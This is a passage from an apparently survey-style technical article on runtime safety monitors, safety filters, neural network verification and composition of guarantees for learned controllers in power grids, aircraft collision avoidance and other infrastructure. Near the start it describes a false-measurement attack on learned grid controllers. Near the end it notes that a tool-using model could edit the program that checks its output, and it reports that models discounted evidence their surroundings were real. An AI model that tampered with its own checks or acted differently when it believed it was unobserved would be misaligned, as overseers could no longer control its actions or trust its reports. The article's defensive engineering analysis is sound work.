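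The first task was to keep voltages and line flows within limits. The score subtracted penalties for violations and lost energy. On a grid with 39 nodes, the attack lowered one learned controller's average score from −1.42 to −8.21 and another's from −2.91 to −15.44. The score of a classical controller that used an approximate model of the grid fell only from −1.41 to −2.44. In a separate attack on a six-node grid, false measurements led a learned controller to charge a battery at peak demand, which overloaded a line for more than 8 of 24 hours.

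In the other task, the controller had to keep a grid running by switching lines and rearranging connections. The attack cut the average survival time from 17.9 steps to 4.9, while random noise of the same size reduced it only to 14.4.

A filter could block some of these harmful actions, but not reliably if it uses the same false measurements. It would need independent sensors or a margin large enough to cover the 5 percent error.

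*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a shield on a similar task in the simulator Grid2Op. The controller had to keep a grid running for 200 steps without loading any line beyond its limit. It could disconnect a line or do nothing. The shield simulated each action one step ahead and replaced any that would overload a line with the do-nothing action.

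Malik compared an ordinary learned policy with a two-level one, in which the high level proposes changes to the grid's layout and the lower level carries them out. One test disconnected a line on a 14-node grid, and another moved the controllers to a much larger grid without retraining. The limit for peak loading is 1.

| Test | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Rejected actions per run |
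|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line outage | Ordinary policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Line outage | Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Line outage | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Ordinary policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield without the two-level policy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Two-level policy | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

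Malik describes safety in this system as an invariant, but the shield comes with no proof that the invariant holds. With the shield in place, the ordinary policy's average peak loading after an outage was still 1.14, well over the limit. Doing nothing can be unsafe, because an outage can leave other lines overloaded. The shield also does not account for overloads that develop after the next step, and Malik leaves a longer forecast to future work. A proof would have to cover those later steps and every outage on a stated list, much as grid operators screen for failures in advance.

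The results also give little evidence of how much the shield contributes to the best system. In the outage test, it rejected only one action in every four runs of the two-level policy, so the policy probably accounts for most of the improvement. Malik did not report results for that policy without the shield in this test. On the large grid, even the ordinary policy survived all 200 steps.

### Where filters fail

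Sometimes no available action satisfies the constraint. In the 10-metre tank with an unmeasured inflow of up to 0.1 metres a minute, the filter allows no further filling at 9.8 metres and requires the controller to remove water above that level. If the tank has only an inlet valve, the controller cannot remove water, and a persistent inflow will eventually cause an overflow.

Engineers can look for such conflicts before they install a filter. For systems with linear dynamics, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that identify the states in which the filter's calculation has a solution. It also identifies conflicts that no choice of α can remove. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines and robots, recommends a separate fallback for cases in which the calculation fails during operation.

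Actuators can also be too slow. Suppose the tank is filling at 0.8 metres a minute and the valve takes five minutes to close at a steady rate, letting in another 2 metres of water. With α = 0.5, the filter first reduces the flow at 8.4 metres, so the level reaches 10.4 even though the filter's commands were correct at every moment. The designer has to subtract from h the water that will enter while the valve closes, just as the car's filter subtracts the braking distance.

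Like a Simplex monitor, a filter depends on an accurate model and working sensors. Ames and colleagues point out that the condition ḣ ≥ −αh pushes a system back towards safety after a small violation, because it forces h to rise when h is negative. This helps if the designer set the limit below the level at which damage occurs. Predictive filters do not recover automatically, since a small deviation can leave them without any valid sequence of actions. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second calculation that always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

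A filter enforces only the constraints that someone wrote down. The tank's filter would let a controller switch a pump on and off every few seconds until the pump wore out. Filters also commonly omit stability, so a system can stay within its limits without ever settling at the desired state. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds stability as a requirement. Other constraints are hard to express as a function h, unlike a limit on a tank's level, which is a single number. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes filters for conversations and gives the example of an assistant that should specify a microwave-safe bowl, but nobody has a complete list of the ways advice can hurt someone.

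A learned component can become dependent on being corrected. If a shield replaces a dangerous action during training, but the learning algorithm credits the resulting reward to the action the component proposed, training does not discourage the component from proposing it again. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the best policy under this scheme may well include unsafe proposals. Penalising these proposals discourages them but does not guarantee that they disappear, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

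This makes losing the filter more dangerous. In Malik's outage test, the shield rejected about one in seven of the ordinary policy's actions. An operator can track the rejection rate, and a rise may be an early sign of distribution shift. But the operator can't conclude from a low rate in normal operation that the component would be safe without the filter.

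## Proving a learned component correct, and covering what cannot be proved

Simplex monitors and safety filters require no assumptions about the learned component. If that component is a small neural network, engineers can sometimes prove that it behaves correctly on most inputs and keep a fallback only for the rest.

Neural network verification proves statements of the form "for every input in region X, the output lies in set Y". Unlike the builder of a learned index, engineers cannot test every input, because the region is usually continuous.

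### Bounds for a network with two hidden units

Suppose a network reads the water level x in a tank, between 0 and 2 metres, and sets a pump's flow y in cubic metres a minute. It has two hidden units, a and b:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

y = a − b

Units of this kind, which replace negative values with zero, are called ReLUs. An engineer wants to prove that the flow never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method computes an interval for each unit in turn. If x is between 0 and 2, a is between 0 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1. The flow, a − b, is then at most 2 − 0 = 2 and at least 0 − 1 = −1. These bounds do not prove the limit, although the limit holds. The true flow equals x up to a level of 1 metre and stays at 1 above it. The upper bound is loose because it combines the highest a with the lowest b, which never occur at the same water level.

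One remedy is to split the region. For levels of 0 to 1, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2 metres, the same calculation gives upper bounds of 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which proves the limit. Another is to keep each bound as a formula in x. Between 1 and 2 metres, both units are active, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1 exactly. If a unit could be either active or inactive in the region, the verifier encloses its output between two straight lines, so the bound becomes somewhat loose again.

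Bounds usually get looser with every layer, because each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before. If another unit computed y − y, the true result would always be 0, but the interval would run from −3 to 3. Splitting the inputs into smaller ranges tightens the bounds, but the number of cases grows rapidly. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) point out in *Closing the Loop* that dividing each of 10 inputs into 10 parts gives 10 billion combinations. A verifier can instead split on whether each ReLU is active, but n undecided units can require up to 2ⁿ cases.

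### What verifiers can handle

An annual contest compares the available tools. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and 11 teams with 13 tools took part in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with bounds expressed as formulas and runs on graphics processors.

The smaller networks in the contest include those for the aircraft system ACAS Xu, which have 300 hidden units and five inputs. Tools can prove properties of networks this size over large parts of the input space. The benchmarks also include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. For image classifiers, tools usually try to prove that the label stays the same when the pixels of one particular image change slightly, so each image needs its own proof. The winning tool can also process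 transformers, the type of network behind language models, but foundation models typically have billions of parameters.

Verifiers are software and can be wrong. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that the competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. They also explain that many verifiers analyse the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds, so an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that were slightly outside the stated limits, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Since 2026, only an exact counterexample can refute another tool's proof. As a simple precaution, engineers can prove a slightly stricter limit than the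 system needs.

### ACAS Xu: small networks with a table for the exceptions

ACAS Xu helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Once a second it chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its designers precomputed scores for the advisories over a grid of possible encounters and stored them in tables of about 4 gigabytes. The latest versions of one flight management computer have only 512 megabytes of memory, as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*.

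Small neural networks can replace the tables, but only approximately. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the 45 most widely studied networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 percent of states where the tables advise "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of states where the tables require a turn. This weakness is hard to see in an overall accuracy figure because most states require no turn.

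Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, propose a hybrid that uses the networks only where they provably agree with the tables:

1. They divide the input space into boxes whose corners are grid points of the tables.
2. For each box, they collect the advisories the tables give there. A verifier then checks that the network gives no other advisory anywhere in the box.
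3. If the check fails, they store the box and its table entries in what they call a safety net.
4. In flight, a small program first checks whether the current state is in a stored box. If so, the system uses the table entries, and otherwise it uses the network.

The tables give a single advisory in 87 percent of boxes, so a network that passes the check matches them exactly there. In the other boxes, which lie on the boundaries between advisories, the network may give any advisory that the tables give in that box. The proof also covers every state between the grid points, which a test at those points would not.

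Damour and colleagues first ran a fast verifier, which took about 15 minutes per network design. Slower, exact tools then took 48 to 63 hours to check the boxes it left undecided. For their two chosen designs, the failed boxes took up about 4 kilobytes, compared with 974 kilobytes for the earlier networks. Christensen and colleagues cite larger figures for the same two designs, 162 and 39 kilobytes, but both are still tiny compared with the tables.

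The study covers only part of the problem because verification takes so long. The study fixes the speeds of both aircraft and assumes that they are already at the same altitude, which leaves 304,000 boxes. Variable speeds would multiply that number by 121. At the same rate per box, the exact tools would then need at least eight months of computing, although many machines could share the work.

Christensen and colleagues avoid formal verification by testing the networks at every grid point and storing each mistake. They use two simplified, open-source systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical avoidance:

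| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Average time per decision on an ordinary processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

The method works with any network, because a worse one only needs a longer list of exceptions. But the guarantee holds only at grid points, and the system rounds every real state to the nearest one. The paper compares the sizes of its systems with that of the full ACAS X tables, which take at least 4 GiB but cover many more situations. For these simplified systems, a plain array with one byte per advisory would take about 2 MiB for one and 35 MiB for the other, less than the networks and exceptions combined. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the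 vertical system to about 20 MiB.

Boniol and colleagues remove the learned component. They convert each table into a binary decision diagram, which finds the advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and stores repeated parts only once. This reduces each of the five tables from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, with the same advisory at every grid point. On four small computers suitable for aircraft, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks. The diagrams omit the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when avoiding several aircraft at once, but with a single intruder they are a better choice than a network with a safety net. Engineers who already have a complete table of correct answers should try exact compression before training a network.

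### Power grids: a network that never passes a dangerous case

When a power line fails, its current shifts to other lines and may overload them. US rules require grids to withstand the loss of any single component, but two can fail together. A grid with 1,000 lines has 499,500 possible pairs, and operators usually check only a selection of them. An ordinary neural network could screen all the pairs quickly, but it may classify a dangerous case as safe (a false negative). The opposite error, a false alarm, leads only to extra caution or another check.

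Christianson, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks*, design a network that has no false negatives. Let the vector x list the net power fed into the grid at each node. In a standard linear model of a grid, each line limit after each outage has the form

a_j · x ≤ b_j,

where j numbers the limits. The safe states are those that satisfy every limit. They form a convex set, meaning that any state on a straight line between two safe states is also safe.

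The network computes a number f(x) and passes x as safe if f(x) ≤ 0. Its hidden units are ReLUs, and the weights between hidden layers cannot be negative. This makes f a convex function, so the set of states that the network passes is convex too. Training then includes a check and a correction:

1. For each limit j, an optimiser finds z_j, the largest value of a_j · x among all states that the network passes. Because f is convex, this does not require splitting into cases.
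2. If z_j ≤ b_j for every j, the network has no false negatives.
3. Otherwise, let r be the largest ratio z_j/b_j and replace f(x) with f(rx). This shrinks the set of passed states by a factor of r around a state known to be safe, until the set fits inside the limits.

For example, suppose the power at one node may safely be between 80 megawatts below and 100 above a reference value, but the network passes everything from 60 below to 120 above. The two ratios are 60/80 = 0.75 and 120/100 = 1.2, so r is 1.2. The corrected network passes states from 50 below to 100 above. It no longer passes unsafe states, but it raises false alarms between 80 and 50 below.

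With many inputs, shrinking the set only after training can remove most of it. In the test by Christianson and colleagues, which had 26 dimensions, shrinking the set by a factor of 1.2 in each dimension reduces its volume by more than 99 percent. They therefore apply the correction in every round of training after a warm-up, so the network learns a shape that needs little shrinking.

In tests on a standard model grid with 39 nodes, with failures of up to two lines, the network was 10 to 20 times as fast as checking every limit. It classified no dangerous cases as safe and raised false alarms in 2 to 5 percent of safe cases. Ordinary networks raised false alarms in only 0.5 to 1 percent of safe cases, but they classified 1 to 3 percent of dangerous cases as safe.

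An operator can remove the false alarms by running the full check on every case the network flags. If the network is 20 times as fast as the full check and flags a tenth of all cases, the two steps together give the same answers as running the full check on every case, in 15 percent of the time.

The network can also speed up the search for the cheapest safe way to run the power stations. The smallest version made the search almost 10 times as fast and raised the cost by at most 0.1 percent on average. In about 1 percent of cases, it found no acceptable plan although one existed.

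The proof covers only the linear model and the outages on the list. Real power flows are not linear. Christianson and colleagues also excluded outages that split the grid or that were unsafe more than 90 percent of the time, because operators should handle these separately. If a line limit changes, someone has to repeat the check. They leave larger grids and the non-linear model to future work.

### Bloom filters and one-sided guarantees

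The screening network may make one kind of error but never the other. Databases have long used structures with the same property. A Bloom filter, which is a compact summary of a set of keys, may report that a key is in the set when it is not, but it never misses a key that is. RocksDB can use a Bloom filter to skip files.

Kraska and colleagues proposed a learned version of the Bloom filter in their 2017 paper on learned indexes. A model scores how likely a key is to belong to the set, and the system accepts the key if the score exceeds a threshold. The builder runs the model on every stored key and puts any that the model rejects into an ordinary Bloom filter. When the model rejects a key during a lookup, the system checks this backup filter before reporting that the key is absent. Every stored key therefore passes one test or the other, however inaccurate the model is.

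Suppose a browser keeps a list of one million dangerous web addresses and may wrongly block 1 percent of harmless ones. An ordinary Bloom filter needs about 9.6 bits per address for this, or 1.2 megabytes. Suppose also that a model recognises 60 percent of the listed addresses and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of harmless ones. A backup Bloom filter then has to hold only the 400,000 addresses the model misses. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, the backup filter takes up 0.55 megabytes, and the total false-alarm rate is still about 1 percent. The learned version saves space if the model is smaller than 0.65 megabytes.

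The guarantee of no false negatives holds under any distribution shift because it rests on a check of every stored key. The model's false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, however, is an average over test data. If users start to visit different sites, or an attacker chooses addresses that the model wrongly flags, the rate can rise as high as 100 percent. Designers therefore need to decide which error is dangerous and make sure the proof covers it.

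### Cheaper proofs for the classical parts

Monitors, fallbacks and filters are also software, and a bug in one of them can invalidate the guarantee for the whole system. Until recently, proving such programs correct took too much work for most projects. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel that can keep programs isolated from one another. Its proof took 20 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof code for 8,700 lines of kernel code, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025).

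Language models have reduced the effort these proofs take. Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that its model Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic collaborated with the company Theorem on the project, which also turned up bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

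The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the proofs extend these tests to all inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that 239 test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

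Most computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 program under Linux, including its standard library. Human experts guided the AI models in this work. Because the proof is about the compiled program, it need not assume the compiler is free of bugs.

An unreliable language model can still be used to write proofs because, as Kleppmann points out, a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model can then try again. Sha's sorting system relies on the same arrangement.

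The proofs for the 123 libraries show that the test programs do not fail in certain ways, whereas seL4's proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, so the results are not directly comparable. A proof that a braking monitor does not crash would not show that it switches to the fallback when it should.

### What the proof leaves to the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove takes up more of the work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions are now the bottleneck. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

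ACAS Xu shows how hard it can be to write a correct specification, even for a system with a handful of inputs. Researchers wrote ten properties that a safe system should have and proved them for some of the networks. When Boniol and colleagues checked the same properties on the original tables, four of the ten failed for at least one table. Either the tables are wrong in those states or the properties are, and a proof cannot determine which. Damour and colleagues' hybrid system reproduces the tables faithfully, so it would also reproduce any mistakes in them.

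ACAS Xu has tables to compare with, the grid has line limits and the Bloom filter has a list of keys, but perception has no such reference. To prove that a camera system detects every pedestrian, engineers would first need a mathematical definition of all the images that show one. A program that implemented that definition would make the network largely unnecessary. Verifiers instead prove that small changes to an image do not change the label the network gives it. If the network has mistaken a pedestrian for a shadow, such a proof shows only that it will make the same mistake on similar images.

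Free text is harder still because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, it has no standard measure of error. Before any theorem can apply, someone has to convert the text into a defined type of value and specify what counts as an error for the task. Suppose a language model reads a maintenance log and recommends a pump flow. Engineers can prove that the flow sent to the pump never exceeds 1.5 cubic metres a minute, but they have no formal definition of what it means for the model to understand the log.

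## Why guarantees for parts do not add up to a guarantee for the system

Most infrastructure runs on chains of components, where each one's output is the next one's input. Even if every component has a proven worst-case ratio, the chain may not have a useful one, because each proof compares a component's result only with the best possible result for the input that component received.

Suppose a company has 80 computing jobs ready on Monday morning, and each needs one hour on one server. Three components handle them:

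- A model forecasts the total hours of work.
- A capacity planner rents servers by the hour, at the lowest cost that gets the forecast work done within the week.
- A scheduler divides the rented servers among the jobs. It doesn't know the job lengths, so it uses equal sharing, which keeps the total completion time within twice the optimum.

The forecast of 80 hours is exactly right. One server for 80 hours costs the same as 80 servers for one hour, so both plans are optimal, and the planner happens to pick the single server. With equal sharing, all the jobs finish after 80 hours, so their completion times add up to 6,400 hours. The best possible total on one server is 3,240, so the scheduler is within its guaranteed ratio of 2. But with 80 servers, every job would have finished after one hour, for a total of 80. The system's total is therefore 80 times what it could have been at the same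 price. With n jobs the ratio would be n, so it has no upper limit, even though the product of the components' ratios is only 1 · 1 · 2 = 2.

In their September 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues give three conditions under which component bounds carry over to a system. They call these conditions expository. Each combines elementary inequalities to show which facts are missing, and none is a general theorem about composition.

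### Costs that add up

Suppose the system's cost is the sum of its components' costs, and component i pays at most a_i times OPT_i, the lowest possible cost for the problem it receives. Let OPT_sys be the lowest possible cost for the whole system. If there is a number β, greater than 0 and at most 1, such that in every case

OPT_sys ≥ β · (OPT_1 + … + OPT_m),

then

system cost / OPT_sys ≤ (largest a_i) / β.

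This holds because the total cost is at most the largest a_i times the sum of the separate optima, and that sum is at most OPT_sys/β.

Two pumping stations that serve separate towns and have separate bills meet the condition with β = 1. If their ratios are 1.5 and 2, the ratio for both together is at most 2.

In the server example, let each server-hour cost 1, and each hour until a job finishes also cost 1. The planner's optimum is 80 and the scheduler's optimum on its single server is 3,240, for a sum of 3,320. The best overall plan costs 80 + 80 = 160. So β is at most 160/3,320, or about 0.05, and the bound is at least 41.5. As the number of jobs grows, β shrinks towards zero and the bound becomes useless.

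Fixed terms outside the ratio, such as the thousand extra misses that one randomised caching method may have, add up across components. A randomised component's bound must also hold whatever happened earlier in the chain. The bound can fail to do so if two components generate their random numbers from the same seed.

### Cascades

In a cascade, only the last component's cost counts, and the earlier ones affect it by changing the problem that remains. Let d_i limit how much component i can worsen the best achievable result:

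OPT_{i+1} ≤ d_i · OPT_i.

If the last component has ratio r_m, then

system cost ≤ r_m · d_1 · d_2 · … · d_{m−1} · OPT_1.

With a final ratio of 2 and factors of 3 and 1.5, the system's ratio is at most 2 · 3 · 1.5 = 9.

The 80 jobs can illustrate these numbers. This time the model forecasts the number of jobs, and the planner may rent at most one server per forecast job. The model forecasts 16 jobs, a fifth of the true number, and a budget limit then restricts the planner to 10 servers.

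| Stage | Servers available | Best possible total completion time | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | 80 | 80 hours | |
| After the forecast | 16 | 240 hours | 3 |
| After the planner's decision | 10 | 360 hours | 1.5 |

With equal sharing, all the jobs finish after 8 hours, for a total of 640. That is 8 times the original optimum and within the bound of 9.

The formula does not contain the ratios of the forecast or the planner. In the first example, the planner was optimal by its own measure, yet it worsened the best achievable result by a factor of 40.5. Engineers have to prove each d_i separately, and they may have to restrict a component to do so. For example, if the planner must always rent at least one server for every two jobs, and the job count is right, its factor is at most 1.5 whatever the lengths of the jobs. The formula also helps engineers decide what to improve.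 Cutting the forecast's factor from 3 to 1.5 lowers the bound to 4.5, the same bound they would get by making the scheduler perfect instead.

### Errors passed on at a bounded rate

A smoothness bound can carry over if each step amplifies errors by a limited amount. Suppose component i's output is off by at most g_i, and the step to the next component stretches any difference by a factor of at most L_i. The error in the next component's input then satisfies

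η_{i+1} ≤ L_i · g_i + (any new error that arises at this step).

A planner that provides one server for every five jobs has L = 0.2. If the forecast is off by 50 jobs, the plan is off by 10 servers, plus up to 1 for rounding. The scheduler's smoothness bound, if it has one, then applies to an error of up to 11 servers.

Errors can grow quickly when L is above 1, so five steps with L = 2 can turn an error of 1 into 32. Some steps have no useful limit on how much they amplify an error. If the planner opens a second server hall as soon as the forecast exceeds 1,000 jobs, forecasts of 1,000 and 1,001 lead to very different plans. Zhao and colleagues add that a component with several inputs needs a joint bound for all of them, not just a separate check of each.

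### Safety limits that interfere

Safety invariants do not involve ratios, and a filter on the last valve in a chain works however bad the earlier forecasts were. But the proof that it works depends on assumptions about neighbouring equipment. In the earlier example of a 100-cubic-metre tank, starting to close the valve at 90 cubic metres is safe only because the inflow never exceeds 2 cubic metres a minute. Suppose a second tank upstream has its own safety filter, which drains excess water into the same pipe and raises the inflow to 4 cubic metres a minute. Up to 16 cubic metres can then enter the lower tank during the 4 minutes the valve takes to close, so the tank can overflow even though both filters work as designed.

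### Predictions that cost time and computing

Competitive ratios usually include no penalty for requesting predictions. Zhao and colleagues propose adding κq to an algorithm's objective value, where q is the number of predictions it requests and κ is the penalty for each, in the units of the objective. If an algorithm requests one prediction in each of T steps, this adds κT/OPT to its ratio.

Suppose a cache handles a million requests and makes one prediction for each, and a prediction takes a thousandth as long as a miss. The predictions together take as long as 1,000 misses. If the best policy has 100,000 misses, this adds only 0.01 to the ratio. If the best policy has 1,000 misses, the predictions add 1, so a policy with a consistency of 1 has a consistency of at least 2 once prediction time is counted. Some caching algorithms cited in the survey reduce this time by consulting the model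 on only a vanishing share of requests.

Delays also add up along a chain. Three models that each take up to 40 milliseconds can together take 120 and miss a 100-millisecond deadline that each would meet alone.

### Decisions that shape later data

The three conditions apply to chains without loops. A forecasting model that learns from the system's own logs creates a loop, because earlier decisions affect what the logs contain.

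Suppose 80 jobs arrive every week, and the planner provides capacity for 90 percent of the forecast to save money. The system turns away the other jobs without logging them. The first forecast, 80, is correct, but the system logs only 72 jobs. If the model repeats the last logged figure, it forecasts 72 for the second week, and the system then logs about 65. By the tenth week the system handles only 28 jobs and turns away 52. Every forecast is higher than the number of jobs logged that week, so the forecasts look too high, but after the first week they are all below the 80 jobs that actually arrive. Logging the rejected jobs would stop the decline.

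A robustness bound still covers each week's decision, but a smoothness bound does not limit how much that decision increases the next week's error. Zhao and colleagues list feedback loops like this among the problems that a fuller theory of composition would have to solve.

### Failures with a common cause

A backup protects best when it fails independently of the main system. If each fails independently on one day in 1,000, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. If one in ten of the main system's failures also disables the backup, both fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days.

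UK air traffic control had a failure of this kind on 28 August 2023, in conventional software with no learned component. The system that processes flight plans received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris with a rare combination of features. BTW Media explains that the software calculated an exit from UK airspace that came before the entry, partly because a waypoint name was ambiguous. The software then stopped, as its designers intended, to keep apparently corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup had separate power and data feeds but ran the same software on the same type of hardware. According to official findings quoted in The Independent, it received the same plan and failed in the same way. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. Controllers continued to manage aircraft safely, but The Stack reports that 2,000 flights were grounded and more than 700,000 passengers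 had delays or cancellations.

An input that misleads one copy of a trained model is likely to mislead identical copies. If many utilities use one model version, they may all get the same wrong forecast on the same day. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's AI system for engineering and operations, and cite experience with digital controls in nuclear plants. In those plants, faults shared by identical copies of software are the main common-cause concern, and the established defence is to use different designs. But Sha doubted that different designs alone make software robust, so a fallback that is both simple and different is easier to justify than a second complex model.

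A fallback may also share sensors, power or a network with the component it replaces. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) points out that AI is becoming essential to managing the power grid and communications networks, while the data centres that run it need electricity, water and telecommunications. If a grid operator relied on a cloud-based model to restore power after a blackout, the same blackout could cut off access to the model.

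### When many fallbacks are needed at once

Even a fallback with no shared parts may be unable to serve everyone at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports. Waymo's self-driving taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The delays sometimes added to the congestion.

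Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Some of the stopped cars also blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that staff may then have to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

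Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars normally sends 5 requests a minute, and the staff can answer 10 a minute. If a blackout makes every car send a request at once, the last one waits 100 minutes. A safety argument that depends on an answer within one minute holds for only 10 of the 1,000 cars. The UK flight-plan failure led to a similar bottleneck. Processing capacity fell from 800 plans an hour to about 60, so one normal hour's plans would have taken staff more than 13 hours.

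The last fallback in a water or power plant is often staff operating the equipment by hand. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, calls for US AI security policy to make resilience a central goal. The coalition cites a survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours (reported by The IT Nerd, 2026, in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

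The figure comes from a 2026 survey of 696 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a company that sells cybersecurity training. SANS asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production by hand for that long without the central control system (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Fifteen percent said they were fully capable, 34 percent said partially and 40 percent did not know, so the survey does not show that the other 85 percent would have to shut down. Excluding those who did not know, about a quarter said they were fully capable.

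These answers are estimates, and few organisations have tested them. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports that 29 percent test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16 percent have never formally tested them. Hinton describes the respondents as industrial security professionals, so some may not run the equipment themselves, which could explain part of the uncertainty. Seven companies sponsored the survey, and several sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

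In a separate survey, every security executive who answered expected production to continue if an attack fully compromised their company's office IT, and 62 percent expected to rely on manual controls for a time. SANS does not give the number of executives, and it asked them a different question, so the two sets of answers are not directly comparable. The executives also reported that only 58 percent of their emergency exercises require plant managers and frontline operators to take part.

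Staff numbers limit how many sites an operator can run by hand at once. In the main survey, 68 percent said that losing one or two key employees would delay their response or put it at severe risk. If a utility has 12 pumping stations but only enough trained staff to run 3 manually, a proof that manual control is safe at each station helps at only 3 stations at a time. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human labour, which could further reduce the number of stations that can be run by hand.

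## Foundation models as a source of advice

A robustness bound holds for every possible prediction, so it also holds when a language model supplies the prediction. In ski rental with λ = 0.5, a skier who takes forecasts from a chatbot still never pays more than three times the optimal cost. For the bound to hold, a program must convert the model's text into the type of value that the proof covers, which in ski rental is a number of days, and use a default when it cannot convert the text. That value must also be the model's only influence on the system. If the algorithm is randomised, the model must also have no access to the upcoming random draws.

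A consistency guarantee is less useful here because it applies only when the prediction is exact. A smoothness bound still holds, but it helps only if someone can limit the error.

Many foundation models can do more than return a value. If a model that forecasts job lengths can also restart servers, the scheduling proof does not cover the restarts. If it can edit files, it could change the trust parameter or the program that checks its output. Competitive ratios do not apply to direct commands to a machine, but a Simplex monitor or a safety filter can still keep the machine safe if every command passes through it.

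Telling the model not to use a tool does not restore the second condition. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues write in *Assured Autonomy* (2026) that "prompts are not enforceable constraints". Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that models whose instructions had described a simulation discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The system itself therefore has to enforce the limits whatever the model's instructions contain, for example by giving the model no network connection.

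### Four roles

Zhao and colleagues distinguish four roles for a language model: predictor, translator, author and explainer.

A predictor supplies a value such as a job's length, and the algorithms in the earlier sections limit the damage if that value is wrong. The limit applies only to the quantity bounded in the proof. For example, a bad forecast can delay an urgent job past its deadline even when total completion time is bounded.

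A translator turns text into structured input, for example a work order into a record with a pump number, a start time and a duration. A program can reject records with missing fields, impossible dates or the wrong units, but not a record that is valid but wrong, such as one that names pump 2 instead of pump 12. Zhao and colleagues add that restricting the output to a range does not limit how much a small change in the text can change the output. The most dangerous case is when the safety proof assumes a translated value is correct. A tank's safety filter can keep the tank within its limits whatever flow is proposed, but if a model misreads the tank's height in a manual as 12 metres instead of 10, the filter enforces the wrong limit. Engineers should confirm such values themselves.

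As an author, the model writes rules or code, such as a fallback controller, before the system runs. Engineers can check the result with tests, a verifier or a proof checker, as they would check a person's work, and the model has no influence during operation. A mistake can still go undetected if the model also writes the specification and makes the same error in both, or if it is allowed to change the rules later without a new check.

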